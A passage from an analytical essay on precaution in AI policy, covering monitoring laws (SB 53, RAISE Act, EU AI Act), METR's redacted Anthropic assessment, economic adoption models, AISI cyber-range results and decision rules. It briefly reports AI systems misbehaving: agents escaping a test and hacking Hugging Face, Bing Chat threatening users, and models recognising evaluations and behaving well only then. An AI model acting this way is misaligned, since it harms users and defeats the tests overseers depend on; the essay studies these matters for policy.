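The second line is the argumentative norm, and the fifth is a duty to investigate. A minister who never complains about the lack of evidence, and never tries to get any, obeys the norm but ignores the duty. The other four premises are enough to support the conclusion without the norm. The norm only blocks the reply that a testing law should wait until somebody has proved the models dangerous, which would be a strange reply anyway because it requires the results of tests that the law would introduce.

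The duty to investigate is a prescriptive principle because it requires the government to find out more when there is a credible threat and the evidence is incomplete. So anyone who derives a testing law from "precaution" has moved from an argumentative version of the precautionary principle to a prescriptive one, though it demands much less than a rule that bans or licenses models.

The duty is easy to defend because evidence is often worth far more than it costs. Let c be the yearly cost of monitoring, q the chance that the findings lead the government to a better decision, and G the average gain when they do. Monitoring is worth its cost if qG is greater than c. For example, if monitoring costs $50 million a year and a better decision would save $10 billion (both figures are invented), q only has to exceed 0.5%. But the same formula weakens the case for monitoring if the government would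 do the same thing whatever it learned, because q is then zero and even very cheap reports waste money.

Lofgren opposed SB 1047 partly because the tests that would reveal a dangerous model did not yet exist. Consistency gives anyone with that worry a reason to support a law that would help produce the tests. This argument does not apply to an opponent who objects only to the expense.

### Rules that produce evidence

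Casper and colleagues give the best-known version of the argument as applied to AI. They think that if governments want evidence-based policy, their first regulatory aim should be to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They think limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules.

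Casper and colleagues are more lenient on licensing than the argumentative norm is. Because a licence limits what a developer may release, they would let a minister cite thin evidence as one reason to delay a licensing requirement. The norm would not let the minister cite a lack of full certainty about the threat as a reason for delay. The two positions are closer if "limited understanding" means not knowing which remedy would work, because the norm allows a minister to cite that doubt.

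Casper and colleagues distrust the existing evidence partly because companies decide how much of it to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive with some users and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, so other developers could learn little from the episode. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

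Their 15 regulatory goals are all process rules, and none depends on which AI risk turns out to be real. One is a government institute that studies AI. Nine are duties to register frontier systems or document matters such as risk assessments by the developer and outsiders, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Two more are meant to keep companies honest in their documentation, by giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, and by letting courts compare a company's documents with its competitors'. The last three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

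Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. Counting the entries in their comparison gives these totals out of 15:

| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
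| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each have a single entry, an AI institute. No jurisdiction had fully adopted a requirement to let independent outsiders assess the risks. That requirement matters most where a government cannot trust a company's own account. The totals are a crude measure because a rule about labelling images counts as much as a rule about reporting a disaster.

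Documentation can also protect people directly. This affects whether the norm applies to monitoring at all, because the norm covers "measures against" a threat, and a report that is only filed away hardly counts as one. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent may later use the document in court. Casper and colleagues argue that if the law forces companies to keep such records and lets outsiders examine them, companies will take more care, since a jury could see what they knew. If that is right, a documentation duty is itself a measure against the threat, and a minister may not cite lack of proof as a reason to postpone it.

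People who want a high standard of proof for strict rules often accept this kind of law. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), whose first author was Rishi Bommasani, called for strong evidence of risk before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues sharply criticised the article for its vague milestones and for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. A year later, Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence. The two camps still disagree about when to restrict models, but both want developers to disclose more about them.

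The California Report's best argument for disclosure is historical. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company's public statements treated such projections as speculative. Policymakers could have waited years without seeing the company's work. Frontier AI companies may not have behaved the same way, and the report explicitly declines to accuse them of it, but they do withhold a lot of information. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers' average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release.

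The report's approach is "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their safety practices and their tests, and independent researchers would check it. Those researchers need legal protection, because testing a safeguard well often means trying to break it, which can violate a company's terms of service. Whistleblowers would need protection too. A system for reporting harmful events would collect evidence after release, when people use a model in ways that its testers did not think of.

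### What the law now requires

California adopted much of this approach in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The law protects whistleblowers but doesn't require an outside audit.

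New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It will give developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are stricter for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them (including adversarially), reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer and, as a last resort, require the developer to withdraw the model.

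All three laws count as monitoring, because a developer may release a model without waiting for permission. Under the European law, the Commission could act on what it learned by having a model withdrawn. California officials who learn of a danger would still need another law to stop the model.

Britain has no comparable statute. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee then asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Liam Byrne's business committee also asked AI companies whether developers should be free to decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI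 and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

### What METR learned at Anthropic

The most thorough recent inspection of a frontier developer was voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help to build their successors, governments may have less and less time to assess each one. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models.

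METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

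Access to private data gave METR details that were missing from the public record. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it did not show how close the speed-up was to twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

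In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also considered a staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The published assessment is much harder to judge. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can see METR's conclusion and roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic could also narrow the inquiry during the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About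 Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

Voluntary access does not always lead to heavy redaction. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators reported no important redactions apart from those they marked in the text. The November assessment was probably redacted more heavily because it dealt with how to do AI research faster, which a competitor would like to know.

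Full disclosure would still have left a lot of doubt. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about those interpretations. A law could let officials read a company's files, but they would face the same scientific uncertainty as the people who wrote them.

Parliament has begun to test what it can obtain by request without such a law. On 27 November, Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a company can show information to a committee without publishing it.

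### Objections that the norm allows

The norm allows opponents of mandatory monitoring to object to its cost, the loss of trade secrets, the false comfort it may give, or the weakness of the tests.

The objection about cost is easiest to answer for large developers. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments and staged releases. A company wrongly covered by a rule usually just has to do some unnecessary paperwork. This answer is weaker for a growing company that has made no such promises, and following different rules in California, New York and Brussels adds work that makes nobody safer. Legislators could remove much of that work by agreeing on common forms and deadlines. The California Report also draws an analogy to seat belts, which protected people without making cars unaffordable.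 But seat belts demonstrably work, while the benefit of many AI reports depends on whether anyone uses them.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because disclosure could increase the danger. If Anthropic published a faster way to train models, its competitors could use it, and governments would have even less time to respond. The usual remedy, which Casper and colleagues propose, is to give regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the original text for five years. These requirements at least keep a company from destroying the evidence or hiding that something is missing.

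Disclosing evidence only to a government office would forgo the benefits of publishing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that current claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify, so it matters more that outside investigators produce and publish new evidence. Developers could then copy each other's safety methods, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones. Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, which other companies should copy, and weakest for research methods that would mainly help them develop AI faster. A disclosure law could treat the two differently, though some documents will contain both.

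Monitoring may also reassure people too much. A company that publishes a long safety report can look safe even if its tests would have missed most dangers. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to state how likely each test was to detect the danger it was meant to find, who carried it out and what access they had. Readers could then give less weight to a pass on a test that would probably have missed the danger.

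The most serious technical objection is that models can recognise when they are being tested. The California Report cites evidence that they often can, so a developer may underestimate the harm a model would do after release. In the earlier example, a thorough test would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time, and a pass lowered the chance of danger from 20% to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognised the test half the time and then behaved well, the test would catch it only 47.5% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 12%. Cotra also worries that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer.

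This is a good reason not to rely on pre-release tests, but it does little to justify rejecting monitoring as a whole. Incident reports record what a model did in real use. Whistleblowers and internal records can reveal what employees noticed, whether or not the model knew it was being watched. These sources are less useful for a catastrophe that happens without warning, because the reports would come too late to prevent it.

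### Which monitoring to choose

The norm itself is neutral between kinds of monitoring, such as a duty to report incidents, a public register or a full outside audit. A government that rejects all of them as too expensive has not violated it.

The duty to investigate is more selective, because it favours measures that impose little burden and could change a decision. Incident reporting fits both criteria well, since the developer usually knows about the incident already and officials can respond to it. Confidential access to internal records is also a good fit, because a government will not get those records by waiting. Outside tests are more useful for dangers that testers know how to detect than for those they can only guess at. Labels on AI-generated images may help against fraud, but a regulator would learn almost nothing about biological weapons from them.

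A regulator also has to be able to use what it learns. Suppose California's emergency office reads in a developer's summary that a model used inside the company has become much harder to control. If the office can only file the summary, the information may not be worth the work of writing it up. Supporters of monitoring therefore have a reason to want some power to intervene, such as the Commission's power to require a withdrawal. They need not support a licence for every model, since officials could use the power only when a report gave them grounds.

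A government that adopts monitoring can still break the norm when it decides on licensing. A minister who says "we will collect reports for three years, and consider licences once the danger is proved" is postponing licensing because the danger is unproved, which the norm forbids however good the reports are. The norm would allow the minister to wait because officials do not yet know which tests a licence should require and the reports will help them choose. Colleagues can check that reason by asking whether the reports cover the tests.

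## When does the norm allow regulators to wait?

The argumentative norm allows regulators to wait if they can name something they will gain by waiting, such as a better test or a cheaper measure. It does not allow them to wait merely because nobody has proved the harm. Suppose two ministers each shelve a licensing bill for a year, leaving developers equally free in both cases. The first breaks the norm by arguing only that the danger is still unproved. The second follows it by explaining that government scientists will finish a good test for biological weapons risks in ten months, and that a law passed now would lock in a poor one.

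In practice, the two reasons can sound alike, because "we need time to learn" could express either. A minister who really is waiting to learn can say what the government expects to find out, roughly when, and how the answer would change its decision. If the government is cutting the budget for testing, its claim to be waiting for evidence is hard to believe.

### Option value

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse step has option value if useful information will arrive in time.

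Suppose a licensing system would cost $10 billion that repealing the law could not recover, because companies would move staff abroad and leave them there. The danger it guards against has a 20% chance of being real, which is enough to justify the system, but a year of research would settle whether it is. Waiting for the research would save $10 billion if there is no danger, for an expected saving of $8 billion. If the danger is real, waiting would leave the country unprotected for a year. If that did $20 billion of harm, the expected loss would be $4 billion, so the government should wait.

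Waiting is no longer the better choice if the research is unlikely to succeed. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question within the year, the average saving falls to $0.8 billion, while the average loss is still $4 billion. In general, waiting is better if r(1 − p)K is greater than ph, where K is the unrecoverable cost, p is the chance that the danger is real, r is the chance that the answer arrives in time, and h is the harm from a year without protection if the danger is real. The figures are invented, but the formula shows why option value is a poor argument against light duties. K is small for a duty such as writing incident reports, because a company that stops writing them after a repeal has lost little.

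Option value can also be a reason to delay the release of a frontier model. A government that passes no law and lets a developer publish a model's parameters gives up the option of withdrawing that model later. So a minister who wants to keep options open has to say whether the law or the release would be harder to undo. Legislatures can repeal a law, though slowly, and they may not be able to bring back a company that left because of it.

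### Two economic models

Economists have built formal models of how fast a society should adopt a technology such as AI while still learning about its dangers. Two of the best known tend toward opposite conclusions.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, it damages every sector that uses it, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

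Nobody knows at first whether the technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without one makes it a little less likely that the technology is dangerous. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. The sectors with the least to lose should switch first, and the rest should follow as μ falls.

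The resulting delays can last decades. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, by which time the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 3%. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, by which time the probability is about 1%.

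A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it becomes more damaging if it goes wrong and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years of delay loses relatively little. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the faster technology starts to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes longer to reach the most dangerous sectors. Where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces, however, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

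Companies bear only part of the damage, so they would adopt the technology too early if left alone. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. In their model, the regulator has to act to delay adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with a different assumption, learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use.

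His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b but, if AI is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm before the second period is also x. Society therefore can't discover the harm without adopting some AI, and is certain to discover it only if the whole economy adopts AI.

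Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. Without any prospect of learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that the chance is 28%, that use reveals harm, and that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. Adopting AI everywhere loses 0.12 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.28 × 4 is −0.12. But there is a 72% chance that AI turns out to be harmless, which makes the second period worth 0.65 on average. Society should therefore adopt AI at once, partly to find out whether it is dangerous. With these figures, this holds up to a 39% chance of harm. (A sign error in the formula in Gans's 2024 draft would put the limit at 61%.)

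The table uses the same figures to work out how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. It assumes that a laboratory would detect a real harm half the time.

| How society learns | If the chance of harm is 20% | If the chance of harm is 28% |
|---|---|---|
| It does not learn | All | None |
| From use, and it can reverse adoption | All | All |
| From use, and it cannot reverse adoption | 69% | 42% |
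| In the laboratory, and it can reverse adoption | All | None |
| In the laboratory, and it cannot reverse adoption | None | None |

The last row is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's case, and Gans disagrees with them most about the second. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, says that learning by doing turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That claim is too strong when adoption is irreversible, because Gans finds that an optimistic society should then slow down and a mildly pessimistic one should try some AI in order to learn.

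Each assumption about learning is realistic for some harms. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, as many medicines do, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may also give them a personal tutor, and only its use in real schools can show which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this objection and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also concede that early adoption may help society to learn, and that this could justify trying a technology in a few sectors. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so the two sides are closer in practice than in their models.

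Learning by doing is least attractive for the gravest risks. Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a society can survive and then respond to. With an engineered virus, the first clear evidence from use might be the catastrophe itself. Learning by doing also requires someone to notice the harm and report it. A minister who cites Gans as a reason for adopting no new duties should explain how officials would learn of the harm without incident reports.

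The norm allows regulators to follow either model, because neither treats a lack of proof as a reason for delay. Both assign the harm a probability and weigh it against the benefits. A minister persuaded by Gans may postpone restrictions, expecting early use to expose problems while people can still fix them. A minister persuaded by Acemoglu and Lensman would delay the technology rather than the protection, and the norm does not restrict delaying technology. To choose between the models, a government needs to know where evidence about a particular risk will come from and what it could still undo when that evidence arrives.

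### Waiting with a trigger

A government can wait for a specified sign of danger rather than a date, as AI companies do in their if-then commitments. It might say that if a frontier model takes over a well-defended test network without human help, developers must restrict that ability to vetted customers within 60 days. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule, since a sceptic expects it never to take effect.

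The main difficulty is setting the trigger early enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, in hours of a human expert's time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that in February the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

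Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks, and a government needs two years to pass a law after the trigger goes off. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, so the trigger has to be five hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold, and the trigger has to be 70 minutes. A government that relied on the older estimate would have acted far too late. Even the newer estimate may be too slow, because the two latest models at the time had already outperformed that trend, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

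Legislators can shorten the delay by passing the law in advance, with duties that begin only when the trigger is met. If the duties could take effect within two months, a trigger at about 30 hours would be early enough. This is still a form of waiting, but it requires some monitoring, even if voluntary, because someone has to test the models and needs access to them.

Google DeepMind plans to defer work on the most speculative risks until there is more evidence, a looser version of this approach. The norm allows this because the company would not insist on conclusive evidence of the gravest harms. Deferral is sensible if the evidence will improve early enough to build the safeguard before anyone needs it. It is risky if the danger could appear suddenly. Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they can save money by classing a risk as speculative, so a government that adopted the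 plan would want outsiders to classify the risks.

A government might also adopt "wait until the evidence is conclusive" as its trigger. This policy postpones protection because the harm is not yet proved, which is the reason the norm bars, and announcing the policy in advance doesn't change the reason. Its defenders could argue that little harm would occur before the proof arrived and that officials could then act quickly. The norm allows this argument, but it rarely works for irreversible harms.

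As worded, the norm allows regulators to set the trigger for action at strong evidence or a particular test result. They could abuse this by choosing a result so extreme that a model would reach it only after doing great damage. Their colleagues can check for this by asking what a model just short of the trigger could already do.

### How fast the evidence on hacking moved in 2026

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, the model started with access to it, and setting off alarms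 carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

At that point, a regulator had a respectable reason to wait, because the doubt was specific and AISI planned to test models against better defences. Some of the evidence came quickly. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second range, which the earlier version could not finish.

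The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

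AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of what a member of the public could get them to do.

Evidence from real attacks came later than the first laboratory warning. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still seen no matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming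 months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Britain therefore heard about the rise about two months after it began, and more than seven months after it became possible to act on the April test.

A regulator who decided in April to wait for a model that could take over a hardened network would have waited until 1 December. One who waited for a visible rise in AI-assisted attacks would have seen that rise a week earlier, when the attacks were already under way. One who wanted conclusive proof that AI hacking can cause a catastrophe would still be waiting.

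A summer without bad news would also have been misleading. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a regulator who had tested only that model might have concluded that hardened networks were safe for now. But in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another group of testers, Irregular, found that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Both economic models treat the absence of bad news as reassuring, which is reasonable only for a technology whose dangers stay the same.

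On hacking, Acemoglu and Lensman were right that people can learn about a danger before it is widespread, since the laboratory warning came before the attacks. But the attacks also support Gans's point about the limits of laboratories. The NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold access to exploit familiar weaknesses. Testing whether the best model can break into a hardened network does not measure how many criminals will use a cheaper one against a careless company.

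A regulator who waited from April to December would have learned much less about remedies than about what the models could do. A minister who doubted in April that models could break into well-defended networks had good reason to change position by December. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results do not show whether better safeguards, or a licence that required them, would stop an attacker. Finding that out would require trials of the safeguards themselves.

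## What must be added before precaution selects a policy?

Precaution can't select a policy without estimates of danger and cost, and a rule for choosing between options with uncertain results. The argumentative norm supplies neither the estimates nor the rule. An invented example shows how much each addition affects the choice of policy.

### Three regulators and one model

Suppose a government must decide what to do about a new frontier model that is dangerous with probability p. A dangerous model does 200 units of harm if left unchecked. Licensing reduces that harm to 40 units but imposes a burden of 10, mostly through delay. Monitoring imposes a burden of 2 and has a 60% chance of giving a timely warning if the model is dangerous. Waiting imposes no burden, but the chance of a timely warning, perhaps from a university laboratory, is only 20%. After a warning, the regulator introduces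 licensing, so the licensing burden and the remaining harm total 50. A harmless model never triggers a warning.

The expected loss from licensing is 10 + 40p. Under monitoring, a dangerous model causes a loss of 50 six times in ten and 200 four times in ten, which averages 110, so the expected loss is 2 + 110p. Under waiting, a dangerous model causes a loss of 50 two times in ten and 200 eight times in ten, which averages 170, so the expected loss is 170p.

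| Probability of danger | Licensing | Monitoring | Waiting | Smallest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | Waiting |
| 8% | 13.2 | 10.8 | 13.6 | Monitoring |
| 20% | 18 | 24 | 34 | Licensing |

Waiting is the best choice when the probability of the danger is below about 3.3%, monitoring is best from there to about 11.4%, and licensing is best above that. Three regulators who agree on every cost but put the probability at 2%, 8% and 20% would therefore choose three different policies. All three would obey the norm, because each acts on an estimate of the danger and none cites a lack of proof.

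A fourth regulator sets p to zero because the harm is unproved, which breaks the norm. Waiting then appears to carry no expected loss, so the regulator waits. If the evidence actually supports 2%, a careful regulator would also wait, and the barred reason does not change the decision. At 8% the same mistake adds 2.8 to the expected loss, and at 20% it adds 16. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake by following Justice Preston in the Telstra case and assuming that the threat was real. That would in effect set p to 1, and the regulator would choose licensing even where the evidence supported only 2%.

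Agreement about the danger is not enough to select a policy either. When the probability of danger is 8%, monitoring is best because it gives a warning 60% of the time. If the chance of a warning is only 30%, the expected loss from monitoring rises to 14.4, and licensing becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of 13.2. The two policies break even when the chance of a warning is 40%. Two officials could disagree about whether a testing regime is above or below that figure, and the norm has no bearing on their dispute.

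Minimising expected loss does select a policy, but it needs a value for p, and for many AI risks nobody has a good estimate. Several philosophers have therefore proposed rules that need less information.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, needs no probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome under licensing is a loss of 50. Under waiting it is 200, and under monitoring 202, because the regulator may pay for the tests and still miss the danger. Maximin therefore picks licensing. It ranks monitoring last, behind waiting, because it does not account for monitoring tripling the chance of a warning.

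Another possibility is that the model is harmless and could lead to a new medicine worth 250, which the licensing process would prevent. Adding this possibility raises the worst loss under licensing to 260, so maximin picks waiting, by 200 to 202. It would do so even if the chance of losing the medicine were one in a million. Someone minimizing expected loss would take that chance into account and, with the danger at 20%, would still choose licensing unless the chance was above 2.4%.

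The result also depends on how finely officials divide the outcomes, even when the facts stay the same. If they treat "the model is dangerous" as a single case and use the average losses for it, the worst figures are 260 for licensing, 112 for monitoring and 170 for waiting, so maximin selects monitoring.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler reason for distrusting maximin as a general rule. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

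The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts this and limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls. The conditions are that nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, that the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum maximin guarantees, that the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and that all the outcomes are realistic. On the last condition, the philosopher Hopster finds that scholars of precaution, who dispute most things, all seem to agree that a far-fetched threat does not justify precaution. Gardiner's everyday example of maximin is insurance, where people pay a small premium to avoid ruin.

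Without the medicine, and with p unknown, the AI example might meet all four conditions. Officials would have to regard a loss of 200 as unacceptable and a loss of 50 as bearable, and care little about the chance of losing nothing. Once the medicine is included, they can hardly say they care little about further gains. Gardiner's rule then no longer applies, which is a more sensible result than an instruction to wait.

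With these conditions, the rule covers few hard cases. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, complains that they make the decision relatively easy. By his account, the precaution must be sure to prevent the catastrophe and must cost very little, and in such cases many other decision rules agree with maximin. So the easy cases do not show which rule to follow when the precaution is expensive or might fail. Gardiner could reply that his conditions at least clarify what people need to argue about. He thinks the dispute over climate policy is really about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. Similarly, a dispute over licensing would mostly be about whether the cost of a licence is small.

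*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, is more sceptical. It points to the varied precautions that navigators take, and denies that one principle captures them or that anyone can rank them from weak to strong.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A regulator can be cautious without looking only at the worst case. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, while still giving good ones some weight. The method starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Ordinary expected value weights each improvement by the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person gives it less weight, for instance by squaring that chance.

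When the danger is 8%, licensing has a worst-case loss of 50 and a 92% chance of losing 40 less than that. The ordinary calculation subtracts 92% of 40 from 50, which gives 13.2. The cautious calculation squares the 92% to get about 85%, so it subtracts less and gives 16.1. The same method gives 19.1 for monitoring and 26.3 for waiting. Licensing is therefore the best choice at 8%, whereas monitoring was best under the ordinary calculation. Squaring lowers the two switching points to about 1.7% and 5.8%, roughly half of what they were.

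This rule also counts the downsides of precaution, which maximin often does not. If there is a 1% chance that licensing would prevent the new medicine, licensing's score rises to 21.1 and monitoring is best again.

Somebody has to decide how much extra weight bad outcomes should get, and squaring is only one possibility. Buchak thinks reasonable people differ widely about this and are unlikely to converge. When a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, she would presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This presumption is attractive for people who would bear the harm and gain nothing, but less so for a patient whose only hope is a medicine the model might help discover, and who might reasonably prefer to take the risk. The method also requires probabilities, so it does not help a regulator who has no idea what p is.

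### Setting a threshold

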